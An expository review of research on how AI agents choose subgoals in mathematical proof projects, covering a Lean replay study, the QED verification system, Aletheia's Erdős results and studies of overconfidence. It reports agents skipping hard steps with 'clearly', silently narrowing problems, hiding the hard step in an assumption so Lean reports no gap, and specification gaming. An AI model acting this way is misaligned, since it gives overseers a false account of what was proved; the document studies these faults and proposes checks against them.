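The leaves of a dependency graph, at the bottom, are items that use no other item in the project. The roots, at the top, are items that no other item uses. Many roots are abandoned side lines of work, so Gyevnár and DeDeo identified the main ones by how much of the project lies beneath them.

All three agents modified items near either end of the graph more readily than items in between. Their odds of modifying an item were lowest one to three steps above a leaf and about three steps from a main root, so they worked on the main result more readily than on the lemmas a few steps below it. Human odds rose steadily with distance from the leaves and were highest close to the main theorems. Compared with people, the agents neglected the middle of the graph, where intermediate lemmas connect basic facts to the final theorem. Gyevnár and DeDeo expect a proof's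 core ideas to be in the middle and call it densely connected, though none of their predictors counts an item's connections.

This effect is small compared with how much a `sorry` raises the odds that an agent modifies an item. At the lowest point of its curve, Claude's odds of modifying an item were about 34% of its odds at the end farthest from the leaves. The figure was 50% for Gemini and 15% for GPT-5.2.

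Position in the graph is also a poor guide to difficulty. A leaf can be a two-line definition or a deep theorem that someone has stated and left to prove later. Leaving the proof for later can itself make the theorem a leaf, because a proof that consists of `sorry` uses no lemmas. The theorem about primes shown earlier would count as a leaf while both its `sorry`s are in place, although its finished proof rests on three lemmas. References to Mathlib don't count as dependencies, so a long and difficult proof built entirely on Mathlib is also a leaf. An agent that works near the leaves may therefore be doing some of the hardest work in the project.

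The measurement is also noisy. Most intermediate versions of a project don't compile, so Gyevnár and DeDeo reconstructed the graph by searching the text for names. Compared with Lean's record of each project's final version, this method found 61% of the dependencies. Its ranking of items by distance from the leaves matched the true ranking fairly well, with correlations between 0.50 and 1.00 depending on the project. For distance from the main theorems, the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, with only 0.32 in the Fermat project, so the claim that agents favour places near the final theorem needs more caution.

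### Surprising statements and surprising proofs

Surprise measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model that has read the file up to that point. Gyevnár and DeDeo computed it mainly with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs:

```
surprise = −(1/n) · [log P(t1) + log P(t2) + ... + log P(tn)]
```

Each t is a token, a fragment of text as the model reads it, and P(t) is the probability the model gave that token given everything before it. Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have a surprise of 1.23. If the last probability were also 0.9, the surprise would be 0.11.

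Agents modified items with surprising statements less often than people did, and items with surprising proofs more often. For Gemini, the difference on statements is no longer statistically significant when another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, does the scoring. Proofs were more predictable after an agent changed them. In proofs that had contained a `sorry`, surprise fell by an average of 1.0 to 1.2 after agents' changes, compared with 0.3 after human changes. Gyevnár and DeDeo conclude that agents seek out unusual proofs and bring their style closer to what a language model would predict.

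Much of that fall may come from replacing `sorry` with a proof. A proof that is little more than `sorry` has so few tokens that one unlikely token dominates the average, but the same token would barely change the average of a finished hundred-token proof. The regression allows for the presence of a `sorry` but not for how much of the proof it replaces, so the apparent preference for "surprising proofs" may partly be a preference for items with no proof at all. Proofs that never had a `sorry` are a better test, and on those the agents lowered surprise by only 0.06 to 0.16, while people left it almost unchanged. The agents do seem to smooth proofs, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

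### Other reasons for the difference

The minimal prompt is the most obvious explanation for why the agents filled `sorry`s. A `sorry` is the only explicit mark of unfinished work in a Lean file, and Gyevnár and DeDeo themselves call the agents' reading of it "arguably not unreasonable". The people in the comparison got no such prompt, and many had been working on their project for months or years. A fairer comparison would use competent Lean users who are new to a project and get the same one-line request, and they might well fill `sorry`s too.

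The replay also presents the same gaps repeatedly. Every run starts from the human version of the files, so a gap the agent has filled is open again at the next commit if the humans left it alone. An agent could choose the same gap at each of fifty commits. The regression doesn't adjust for this repetition, and a few long-lived gaps could account for a large part of the total. The replay can't show what an agent would do after filling the marked gaps either, as it eventually would on a long job of its own.

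All nine projects were public before the models were released, so the finished proofs may have been in their training data. Gyevnár and DeDeo think their estimates are conservative, because any unnoticed use of AI by the human contributors would make the two groups look more alike. But memorization could exaggerate the difference between the groups. If a model has partly memorized how a gap was eventually filled, the gap becomes easier to fill, and the agent may be more likely to choose it.

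The study is missing merge commits, so it would undercount the hardest proofs if people worked on them in separate branches. The analysis is also correlational. A direct test would be to add or remove `sorry`s and see whether the choices change, but Gyevnár and DeDeo point out that this would produce very unnatural files.

These objections could shrink the difference between 19% and 59–92%, but they probably wouldn't eliminate it. They are a stronger challenge to the idea that the agents were looking for easy work. A `sorry` marks something as unfinished, and the unfinished part may be the hardest theorem in the project. The study doesn't measure difficulty directly and uses only rough proxies, such as length and how surprising a statement is. A more direct test would be to run a standard prover on every open gap and check whether agents choose the ones it can close. Letson and colleagues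 already rate the difficulty of gaps by which systems can fill them, and their collection includes four of the nine replayed projects.

### Help with gaps, or interference

People may leave a `sorry` because the proof is routine but tedious, because it depends on results that nobody has formalized yet, or because the statement itself may change. Filling the first kind of gap is useful to them. People later rewrote the statements of 25% of the gaps that GPT-5.2 chose and 48% of those that Claude chose, with Gemini in between. Gyevnár and DeDeo take this as good evidence that much of the filling was premature, but they give no rate for the gaps the agents left alone. If half of all open statements eventually change, Claude chose no worse than chance. Some changes are also trivial and would leave the agent's proof usable. Even so, a person planning to hand over gaps like these should expect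 to discard a fair amount of the work.

The favourable reading is that agents and people could divide the work, with agents writing the basic definitions, closing local gaps and assembling the final theorems while people develop the lemmas in between. That would suit Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), who want AI assistance that leaves people in high-level control of finding the proof, as they write in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*. But it would also mean that agents take no part in the work that mathematicians value most, and an agent working alone on a whole textbook has no person to develop those lemmas.

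Gyevnár and DeDeo worry more about what people might do in response. People who want more help from agents have a reason to write what attracts it, which is short proofs with few connections between them and goals that look familiar. Formal mathematics could then become more uniform without anyone deciding that it should. The nine projects can't be used to test this prediction about incentives, because their contributors were mostly working without agents.

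### Experiments outside mathematics

A few experiments get closer to separating ease from visibility, although none involves a long project. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated household where a model has tasks such as putting a heated mug on a side table. They collected 116 moments when the model had reached the destination with an object it still had to heat, cool or clean. The model could put the object down at once, which satisfied part of the goal but in the wrong order, or leave to do the other part first.

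Liu and colleagues gave JEV, a model built to choose between options, the task of heating a mug and putting it down. JEV gave 64% of its probability to putting the mug down and 15% to the step that had to come first. When the task was only to heat the mug, the necessary step got 78%. All six models they tested moved in the same direction, including GPT-6 Luna and a model based on it. A reminder to think about dependencies changed success rates by −2.8% to +5.2%. An example of how to order the steps helped some models more, but the strongest model's success rate fell from 89.7% to 85.3%.

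Unlike the Lean study, this experiment includes an intervention, and it shows that a quick subgoal can lead a model away from a necessary one it can recognize. The general-purpose models ran with reasoning switched off, so an agent that plans before it acts might do better. The right order was also clear throughout, whereas in a mathematical project the easy piece may be a good place to start.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let players choose their own goals in a potion-brewing game. Each player chose which of six potions to attempt, 144 times. The easier potions took two ingredients and the harder ones took four. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B favoured the easier potions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were close to those of the 175 human players. Most of the models settled on one recipe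 that worked and repeated it, while people gradually explored. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models have since replaced all of these.

Some models leave unfinished work alone even when it is in plain view. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents the files of a fictional public office, with pending reviews and gaps in the records, and told them to "see what needs doing". Nine older or small models mentioned at least one of these problems in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one in 87% of runs, though in 35% of its runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records. The tendency to fill visible gaps may therefore emerge as agents become more capable.

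More capable models also seem less willing to do tedious work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, up to GPT-5.4, choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then carry it out. The models chose the short version more often for dull tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. If the same holds inside a Lean project, stronger agents may be less suited to the routine share of the work than Gyevnár and DeDeo hope. However, the experiment tested length and tedium more than difficulty, since sorting 80 words is no harder than sorting 40.

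The most recent evidence, by contrast, suggests that at least one model prefers difficult tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview choose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600 invented ones. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results, its choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested, and it was the first to show a significant preference for tasks that called for autonomous exploration. However, the test only covered choices between separate tasks. A model that prefers hard problems on a list might still work on the nearest `sorry` when it has to find the problem itself.

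## Skipping the hard step or replacing the problem

An agent with one fixed theorem to prove can't switch to an easier task, but it still chooses how much effort to give each step of the proof, and it can skip the hard ones. If it writes ordinary mathematical prose, without a proof assistant to check that it proves the given statement, it can also prove an easier theorem instead. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report both problems in frontier models. They ran coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on research-level mathematics, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and found seven ways the proofs went wrong. They then built QED, an open-source system that takes a research question and tries to write a complete proof without human help.

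### How a proof can avoid its hardest step

Three of the seven faults are forms of avoidance. Agents proved well-known lemmas at length, then wrote "clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify" in place of a proof of the difficult part. They dropped a plan at its first hard step and started a different one, so the search went on for many rounds without settling anything. They also changed the problem, for instance by altering a quantifier, adding an assumption or presenting a special case as the full theorem. An and colleagues give no counts, so it isn't clear how common these faults were.

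This invented proof skips its hard step and also replaces the problem:

```
To prove: for every whole number m ≥ 2, infinitely many primes
leave remainder 1 on division by m.

1. It is enough to take m = 4, since the other      <-- PROBLEM REPLACED
   cases are similar.

2. Suppose only finitely many primes p1, ..., pk
   leave remainder 1 on division by 4. Let P be
   their product and let N = (2P)² + 1.

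3. P is a whole number, because a product of        <-- ROUTINE DETAIL
   whole numbers is a whole number. So 2P is
   even, and (2P)² = 4P² is a multiple of 4.
   Hence N leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.
   Also N ≥ 5, so N has a prime factor q.

4. Clearly q leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.   <-- HARD STEP SKIPPED

5. So q is one of p1, ..., pk and divides (2P)².
   It also divides N, so it divides
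   N − (2P)² = 1, which is impossible.

6. This proves the theorem for every m.
```

Almost all of the difficulty for m = 4 is in step 4. Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because 21 also leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, yet both of its prime factors, 3 and 7, leave remainder 3. The missing argument uses the fact that N has the form x² + 1. If a prime q = 4k + 3 divided x² + 1, then x² would equal −1 modulo q, and x^(q−1) = (x²)^(2k+1) would also equal −1. But x^(q−1) equals 1 modulo q by Fermat's little theorem. Step 1 is worse, since x² + 1 doesn't help with m = 3, and the general proof needs a different polynomial for each m. The theorem is true, so a reader who checks only whether the conclusion is plausible will find nothing wrong.

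Dropping a plan early can be the right choice. In the earlier example, which assumed that every attempt takes the same amount of work, the agent did best to switch from induction to contradiction after one failure. But if it can repair its induction draft in half the time, with the same chance of success, it should stay with induction. An and colleagues observed that models didn't distinguish between a plan with a fixable error and a plan that couldn't work.

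### The countermeasures in QED

QED runs its agents as separate model calls. Each verifier receives only the problem and the finished proof, because a model that has just written a proof tends to accept it. In simple mode, QED surveys the literature and a prover writes a full proof. Verifiers check the proof, and a verdict agent either accepts it or starts another round. In the new round, the prover can read the previous proof and the objections to it. Several models can also write competing proofs in parallel, which makes QED less dependent on any one model's weaknesses.

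Harder problems go to decomposition mode, where a decomposer agent first writes a plan that lists intermediate claims and how they depend on each other. Each claim has to be a precise mathematical statement, so "show the function grows slowly" isn't acceptable. The decomposer gives every step a difficulty level, marks the key steps (the newest and hardest parts of the proof) and has to criticize its own plan. For the invented proof with m = 4, a good plan would mark "every prime factor of (2P)² + 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4" as a key step.

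The prover then writes a complete proof that follows the plan. It must put every original, nontrivial step between `key-original-step` tags and write those steps in full detail.

A structural verifier checks the result first. It compares the original problem word by word with the claim the proof establishes, and automatically fails the proof if any quantifier, assumption, conclusion or domain has changed. It also checks that the proof is complete and follows the plan, that its subgoals add up to the theorem, and that every cited source exists and contains the quoted result. Models invented or misstated citations often enough that An and colleagues consider the citation check essential.

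A proof goes to a second verifier only if it passes the first, and the second examines it step by step. The checking is split because a single agent that checked everything missed critical errors. The second verifier also enforces the tags. It rejects words like "clearly" inside them, looks for difficult steps that the prover left untagged, and flags routine steps that the prover tagged as original. The invented proof should fail the word-by-word comparison because of step 1, and step 4 should count as an untagged difficult step. However, both verifiers are language models, and one that also treated step 4 as obvious would let it through.

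When a proof fails, a regulator agent decides what to do next:

| Regulator's diagnosis | Next action | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is sound but the proof has errors | Revise the proof | 3 proofs for each version of a plan |
| The plan has gaps | Revise the plan, then write a new proof | 2 versions of each plan |
| The approach can't work | Write a new plan from scratch, with the old ones at hand | 3 plans in all |

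With these limits, QED would write at most 18 proofs before stopping. The regulator can keep a plan after one bad proof, and the limits stop QED from repairing a hopeless plan forever. An and colleagues list 13 decomposition runs from the projects that QED solved. Ten runs never needed a second plan, and eight of those never revised the first. One probability problem took five versions of the proof under a single plan. Because the list covers only solved projects, the counts don't show how well the regulator recognizes a plan that can't work.

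### Five of 18 research projects

Seven experts or groups of experts contributed 18 research projects. They knew of no complete solutions, except that one expert had a proof he hadn't yet released. QED solved five of the projects, two in probability and one each in algebraic geometry, fluid dynamics and inverse problems. The runs used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and each solved project cost about $50 to $1,000. The experts judged all five results original and nontrivial, and compared three of them to work in established specialist journals. Several of the unsolved projects were famous open problems, such as how far a random path in three dimensions gets from its start if it never crosses itself, so QED's success rate on ordinary research questions could be higher than five in 18.

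More strikingly, in runs that used GPT-5.5 throughout, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts confirmed all 17. Leading models' own claims of success were far less reliable in First Proof, the February test described earlier. But 17 is a small sample. Even if 16% of the proofs that QED accepts were wrong, 17 in a row would all be correct about one time in twenty. Many of the 17 probably also came from the fluid-dynamics project, in which QED worked on ten separate statements with this model. An and colleagues report no expert review of the 197 rejected proofs, so it is unknown how many of those were correct.

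These results don't show which countermeasures helped. An and colleagues removed individual parts of QED only on the two probability problems it had solved, and they describe what went wrong without giving success rates. Both problems require a lower bound and a harder upper bound. When the prover didn't have to tag key steps, it worked out the lower bound but only sketched the upper bound. In simple mode, it kept changing strategy and solved neither problem. The simple-mode manuscripts were at most 10 pages long, while the accepted proofs from decomposition mode were 20 and 15 pages. GPT-5.5 Pro alone produced no complete proof in five attempts at each problem.

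The tag result is encouraging and comes closest to directly testing whether a rule can stop an agent from skipping the hard part. But the two problems were selected partly because they showed these faults, and it isn't clear how often each variant ran. Decomposition mode adds both the plan and the regulator, so comparing it with simple mode doesn't separate their effects. No test removed the word-by-word comparison, so there is no evidence of how many altered problems it caught. QED also solved the inverse-problems project in simple mode, so not every success depended on planning.

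An and colleagues avoided larger tests because experts would have had to read many more proofs. But testing the statement check on its own would take little effort. Someone could take correct textbook proofs, alter the problem paired with each one by changing a quantifier or adding an assumption, and count how often the verifier detects the mismatch. QED already includes a standalone verifier that accepts any pair of problem and proof.

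### Questions read in their easiest sense

A word-by-word comparison also can't help when the questioner's wording doesn't match what they meant. In the inverse-problems project, experts asked for a function that satisfied certain conditions, and QED found one in its first round. The experts then saw that it covered only a degenerate case, because their conditions were too weak. They strengthened the conditions, and QED found a better function. An and colleagues reasonably treat this as a fault in the question, but experts still intervened between runs in one of the five successes, if only to correct the problem statement.

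Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia has had the same trouble on a larger scale. Like QED, it works in ordinary language, with separate parts that write, check and revise solutions. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to misread it in whatever way is "easiest to answer", even if an expert would see at once that this reading wasn't intended. The paper connects this with specification gaming, in which a model follows the literal wording of a task but doesn't achieve its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found some specification gaming in every model tested.

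Most of the evidence on Aletheia comes from a week in December 2025, when it attempted 700 problems that a website of Paul Erdős's conjectures listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the results for the 200 proposed solutions that mathematicians could mark right or wrong:

| Result | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
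| Correct, but for a reading Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

About four out of five correct proofs therefore answered the wrong question. Most of these misreadings came from missing information. The website explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia, so it had to guess between valid meanings of terms such as "convolution" and "completeness". A few problems were too easy as written because either the website or Erdős had left something out. Aletheia ran on a November 2025 version of Gemini 3, which Feng and colleagues describe as much weaker than the version available two months later.

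The 50 misread problems could occur even if the agent had no preference for easy readings. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two readings of each question, and can prove the easy reading 30% of the time and the intended one 2%. About 94% of its correct proofs will answer the easy reading, although the agent never favoured it. To find a preference, someone would also have to check how the agent read the questions it failed on. The 137 flawed solutions could provide that evidence, but neither paper reports which reading each one used.

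Aletheia misread far fewer questions in First Proof, where mathematicians had written the problems as precise lemmas. Its two runs, on newer versions of Gemini, produced 12 solutions, and Feng and colleagues mark only one as a misinterpretation. The other run solved that problem correctly. On four of the ten problems, neither run returned a solution. An agent that can report failure has an alternative to answering an easier question, and Feng and colleagues say this ability made Aletheia more useful to the mathematicians who worked with it.

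An agent can solve the wrong problem even when the problem was copied accurately from its source. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 on the Erdős list, which asks whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists. The website's wording matched a 1995 paper by Erdős, but outside experts pointed out that the paper left out a condition on the size of the graph that he had included elsewhere. QED's statement check would have passed the proof, which matched the listed problem, so catching the error required someone who knew the earlier papers.

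### Formal proofs of weaker theorems

A proof assistant won't accept "clearly" in place of a proof, but an agent can still move the difficulty into the statement. Shum (2026), in *From Lecture Notes to Lean*, lists ways in which this can happen in an ongoing formalization of a probability textbook with 127 theorems. A formal version may cover only a special case, or show that some value exists where the book gives a formula for it. It may also add an assumption that contains the hard part of the argument. The invented proof for m = 4 can serve as an example, with only the statements shown:

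```lean
-- The theorem to formalize
theorem primes_one_mod_four (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ q : ℕ, q.Prime ∧ q % 4 = 1 ∧ n < q

-- A weaker theorem: h assumes the hard step
theorem primes_one_mod_four_weak
    (h : ∀ x q : ℕ, q.Prime → q ∣ (2 * x) ^ 2 + 1 → q % 4 = 1)
    (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ q : ℕ, q.Prime ∧ q % 4 = 1 ∧ n < q
```

The assumption `h` is step 4 of the invented proof. An agent can prove the second theorem using only the easy steps, and Lean will report no gap. If the agent instead leaves `sorry` at the hard step of the first theorem, Lean issues a warning. An agent that tries to reduce the number of `sorry`s can therefore appear to make progress by turning one of them into an assumption.

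The assumption can also be in a helper lemma, where someone who reads only the main theorem won't see it. Shum's project therefore has a reviewer match each hypothesis and conclusion in the book with its counterpart in Lean, and inspect the helper lemmas that affect the claim. If anyone changes the statement or a relevant lemma, the task needs another review. Shum gives no figures for how often the review finds a weakened theorem.

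Leaving out a condition can be as misleading as adding one. An early version of the textbook's variance formula compiled without requiring the relevant averages to exist. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so Lean can assign a default value to an average that mathematicians would call undefined. The agent's formal statement was valid, but for some distributions the number in it wasn't a variance. The repaired version requires a proof that the averages exist.

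A wrong definition does more damage because later proofs depend on it. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 to turn a logic textbook into more than 85,000 lines of Lean. One of the book's rules lets you conclude that a statement holds for every x once you have proved it for a variable y, provided you have assumed nothing about y. The agent left out that condition, which comes at the end of a long definition. Without it, you can assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even.

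Lean accepted the definition, and the project's earlier checks missed the error. An agent later tried repeatedly to prove a theorem that depended on the rule. It couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, and a human expert had to trace the problem back to the missing condition. This is the opposite mistake from dropping a plan too early, because the agent kept trying to prove a false statement.

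In other cases, agents worked around a wrong definition instead of correcting it. The workarounds accumulated until people had to undo the whole chain of results built on the definition. Feng, Pu and colleagues attribute this to the effort needed to rewrite the definition properly, though an agent may also not realize that it is wrong. Their system looks for counterexamples to each definition before agents attempt the proofs that depend on it, but experts still spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of its major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

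The theorems that the agents left unproved are mostly hard ones, such as completeness results, which show that a proof system can derive every valid statement. They include some of the most important results in a logic textbook. Feng, Pu and colleagues give two different figures for how many theorems are finished. They say that they proved 86% of the theorems and lemmas, but also that only 81 of the 145 they formalized, or 56%, have complete machine-checked proofs.

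### When narrowing a problem is legitimate

Mathematicians often narrow problems, and one of QED's five successes was on a narrowed problem. A theorem from the 1970s about families of geometric shapes holds when the coefficients are fractions, but it was not known whether it also holds for whole numbers. In February 2026, Arapura, Greer and Zhang showed that the whole-number version fails in degree two. An expert then asked QED about degree one only, and QED proved that it holds there. The expert's question included the restriction, so nobody was misled.

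An agent can also narrow a problem itself if it makes the change clear. The August campaign did this when it claimed only two thirds of the zeros, not the whole Riemann hypothesis. Two of the Erdős problems that Aletheia answered in the intended sense had several parts, and it solved only one part of each. Feng and colleagues classify both as partial solutions. The invented proof would be honest, and fairly useful, if it were presented as a proof of only the case m = 4, with step 4 listed as an unproved lemma. The weaker Lean theorem is a legitimate conditional result if `h` is documented as unproved. Mathematicians often publish theorems that openly assume the Riemann hypothesis.

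Sometimes the original problem has to change because it is wrong. In Shum's project, the agent questioned a textbook theorem about adding integrals over two neighbouring intervals. The theorem claimed that a function integrable on each interval is integrable on both together, and the agent produced a counterexample. The book had a standing assumption that ruled out such cases, but the theorem didn't include it. The agent could have quietly added the assumption and finished the proof. Because it reported the problem, the textbook's author could correct the theorem. The project also separately labels results that the book cites from elsewhere, so that they don't count as proved.

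QED's statement check treats any difference from the original problem as a failure. This stops a special case from passing as the full theorem, but it also rejects special cases that the prover has openly declared. For open problems, a more useful check would stay strict for complete solutions and accept declared partial results under a separate label. The label should give the original statement, the claim proved and the part still missing. This wouldn't stop an agent from switching to a special case whenever the general one looked hard, but it would let the people supervising it see the pattern and send it back to the general problem.

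## Why agents favour easy subgoals

If an agent keeps proving special cases while the general theorem stays open, the remedy depends on the cause. Repeating the goal will help an agent that has lost track of it, but not one that wrongly believes the theorem will be easy to finish later. There are at least seven plausible causes, and more than one may affect the same project. Most of the experiments used programming tasks, games and puzzles, so applying their results to long mathematical projects often involves guesswork.

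| Possible cause | Evidence from formal mathematics | Evidence from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read markers such as `sorry` as requests | Strong correlation, no experiment | Mixed: one stronger model acted on visible gaps, weaker ones mostly didn't |
| The instruction is vague | No comparison of prompts | One model's choices changed with the wording |
| Familiar statements attract agents | Weak correlation | Conjecture |
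| Training rewards finished items | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| Agents misjudge their chance of success | Conjecture | Experiments show overconfidence, and choices that follow from it |
| Agents choose one step at a time | Conjecture | Experiments on a small model, and on others with reasoning switched off |
| The aim fades during a long job | Conjecture | Experiments on models from 2024 |

### Markers and vague requests

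Gyevnár and DeDeo think that agents treat each `sorry` as a request for help. Lean counts a project as complete when no `sorry` remains, so filling one brings the project closer to completion. If this is the cause, agents should respond to the keyword itself and stop favouring a gap when someone hides it. The replay of nine Lean projects supports the first prediction, because the agents' preference dropped steeply just outside the marked items. It didn't test the second, because it left the markers unchanged.

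A small change to the files could test it. Lean has another keyword, `axiom`, that lets later proofs use a statement without a proof, and it gives no warning:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem large_factor (n p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime)
    (h : p ∣ n.factorial + 1) : n < p := by
  sorry

axiom large_factor' (n p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime)
    (h : p ∣ n.factorial + 1) : n < p
```

Both versions state that a prime dividing n! + 1 is larger than n, and neither proves it. An experimenter could switch some gaps from one form to the other. The project's notes would list every gap as unfinished, so that the agent doesn't mistake an axiom for a deliberate assumption. If agents then chose both forms equally often, the keyword would not be the cause.

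Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 18% of the available `sorry` items in an average commit, so markers alone can't explain which ones it picked.

The replay's minimal prompt may have added to the effect, since it didn't say which theorem mattered most. If that vagueness is the cause, agents should work mostly towards the central theorem once the prompt names it, instead of continuing to fill nearby gaps. Gyevnár and DeDeo used one prompt throughout, so their data don't test this.

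Anthropic's task-choice experiment on Claude Mythos Preview provides some evidence that a prompt's wording affects which tasks a model prefers. The model's ranking of the tasks was fairly stable when the prompt asked for the most enjoyable or most engaging task, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 with its usual ranking. When the prompt asked for the most helpful task, the correlation was only 0.48. An agent told to do whatever it likes may therefore choose quite differently from one told to do what the project most needs.

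### Familiar statements

A short, conventional statement is more likely to resemble something in a model's training data than a long one full of definitions from a single project. Gyevnár and DeDeo suggest that this is one reason agents avoid the middle of the dependency graph, where each statement depends on many of the contributors' earlier choices. They also cite evidence that a Lean prover can succeed almost every time on one wording of a theorem and mostly fail on an equivalent wording.

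If wording strongly affects success, an agent that prefers familiar statements may be judging its chances well. Or familiarity may attract agents even when it makes no difference to success. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by writing unusual but equivalent versions of some statements, measuring how often the agent proves each version when assigned it, and then letting the agent choose between versions. If it chose the unusual versions just as often, familiarity would not be the cause.

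The replay only weakly supports this explanation. Agents changed items with surprising statements less often than people did, but those items may have been harder. Length is also weak evidence, because only GPT-5.2 favoured short items over long ones when other features were equal.

### Rewards for finished items

Developers can train a model to write formal proofs by rewarding it whenever a proof assistant accepts one. This training needs goals that a program can check, and developers usually choose them beforehand. The model therefore gets a lot of practice at closing goals but may get very little at deciding which goals matter. A harness that displays the number of open `sorry`s could strengthen the habit of closing goals without considering which ones matter. Under the pv/c rule, an agent that earns one point per closed item should start with the items that are quick and likely to succeed.

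This explanation is plausible but still conjecture. It fits the agents' reluctance to remove items in the replay, since deleting or reorganizing material doesn't close any items. But an agent might also leave other people's definitions alone because nobody told it to delete them or said it was allowed to. The replay prompt didn't include a score, so any effect of rewarding closed items must have come from training. A good test would be to train two copies of a model, rewarding one for closed items and the other for finished projects, and then give both the same files. If they chose the same subgoals, the reward would not be the cause.

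People choose easy cases too. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats, Kouchaki and Gino, 2020) found that physicians in a hospital emergency department tended to choose easier patients when their workload rose. This seemed to increase the number of patients they handled in the short run, but it was associated with worse performance in the long run, possibly because physicians who avoid hard cases get less practice at them. The comparison with agents is loose, because a model whose training has ended doesn't lose skill by avoiding a theorem, though it can still run out of budget before attempting it.

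### Misjudged chances of success

An agent may also choose badly because it doesn't know what it can do. Two groups have measured this on programming tasks, using models that have since been replaced. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, then had them try. Every model was overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which problems they would solve.

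Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks that typically required changes to several files. The estimates came from a separate instance of the same model that could read the files but couldn't run or change anything.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
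| Average estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Average estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate on seeing the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Chance of rating a success above a failure, before work starts | 62% | 53% | 64% |

Guessing would score 50% in the last row, and with only 100 tasks, even Claude's score is statistically compatible with guessing. A model that predicts this poorly which tasks it will complete can't reliably identify the ones that are easy for it, so it may be choosing tasks that only look easy.

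Overconfidence can also make a hard subgoal more attractive. In the earlier project, the theorem would take 20 hours and had a 30% chance of success, while each of the ten lemmas would take 1 hour and had a 99% chance. The theorem had to be worth 66 times as much as a lemma to come first. An agent that overestimates the theorem's chance at 80% will put it first if it is worth just 25 times as much.

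The effect reverses if the project needs every piece and stops at the first failure. An agent that gives the theorem more than an 80% chance of success will then start with the lemmas, because it sees too little risk in the theorem to justify testing it early. Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, and an agent that confident could leave the central theorem until last even if it had no tendency to avoid hard work. This is an inference from the ordering rules, and neither group observed it in a project.

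Doubt during the work could have a more direct effect. Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer how confident it was during each run, with instructions that mentioned signs of confusion. The observer's confidence fell during the run for 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, by roughly the same amount whether the run later succeeded or failed. An agent that acted on such doubts would abandon good attempts almost as often as bad ones. But Barkan and colleagues asked the working model itself after each command, and found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through another set of programming tasks. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear whether a working agent would have these doubts unless prompted to look for problems.

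Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models' estimates of their own success affect their choices. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at recognizing which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour.

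This is direct evidence that experience of failure can make some models more selective. In a proof project, the same caution could make an agent return to the lemmas after one failed attempt at the theorem. Researchers could test this by recording the agent's estimated chance of success on every open item before it chooses, then giving it accurate success rates and letting it choose again. If its choices followed neither its own estimates nor the accurate rates, misjudgement would not be the cause.

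Accurate estimates may be hard to make because steps that are difficult for a model can look trivial. Pushkin and Abbe (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models a puzzle in which rows of red and blue pieces swap places, and included the best strategy in the prompt. On large versions, o4-mini got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. The errors seem to come mainly from miscopying long runs of identical pieces. The strategy alone would probably not reveal where the model would fail.

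### Choosing one step at a time

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model tends to choose the action that looks best now, without working out what it will lead to. They call this a step-wise greedy policy. With invented numbers, a choice in a proof project might look like this:

```
First choice              Gain now    Best gain next    Total
Prove a side lemma            1              1             2
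Draft the main proof          0              5             5
```

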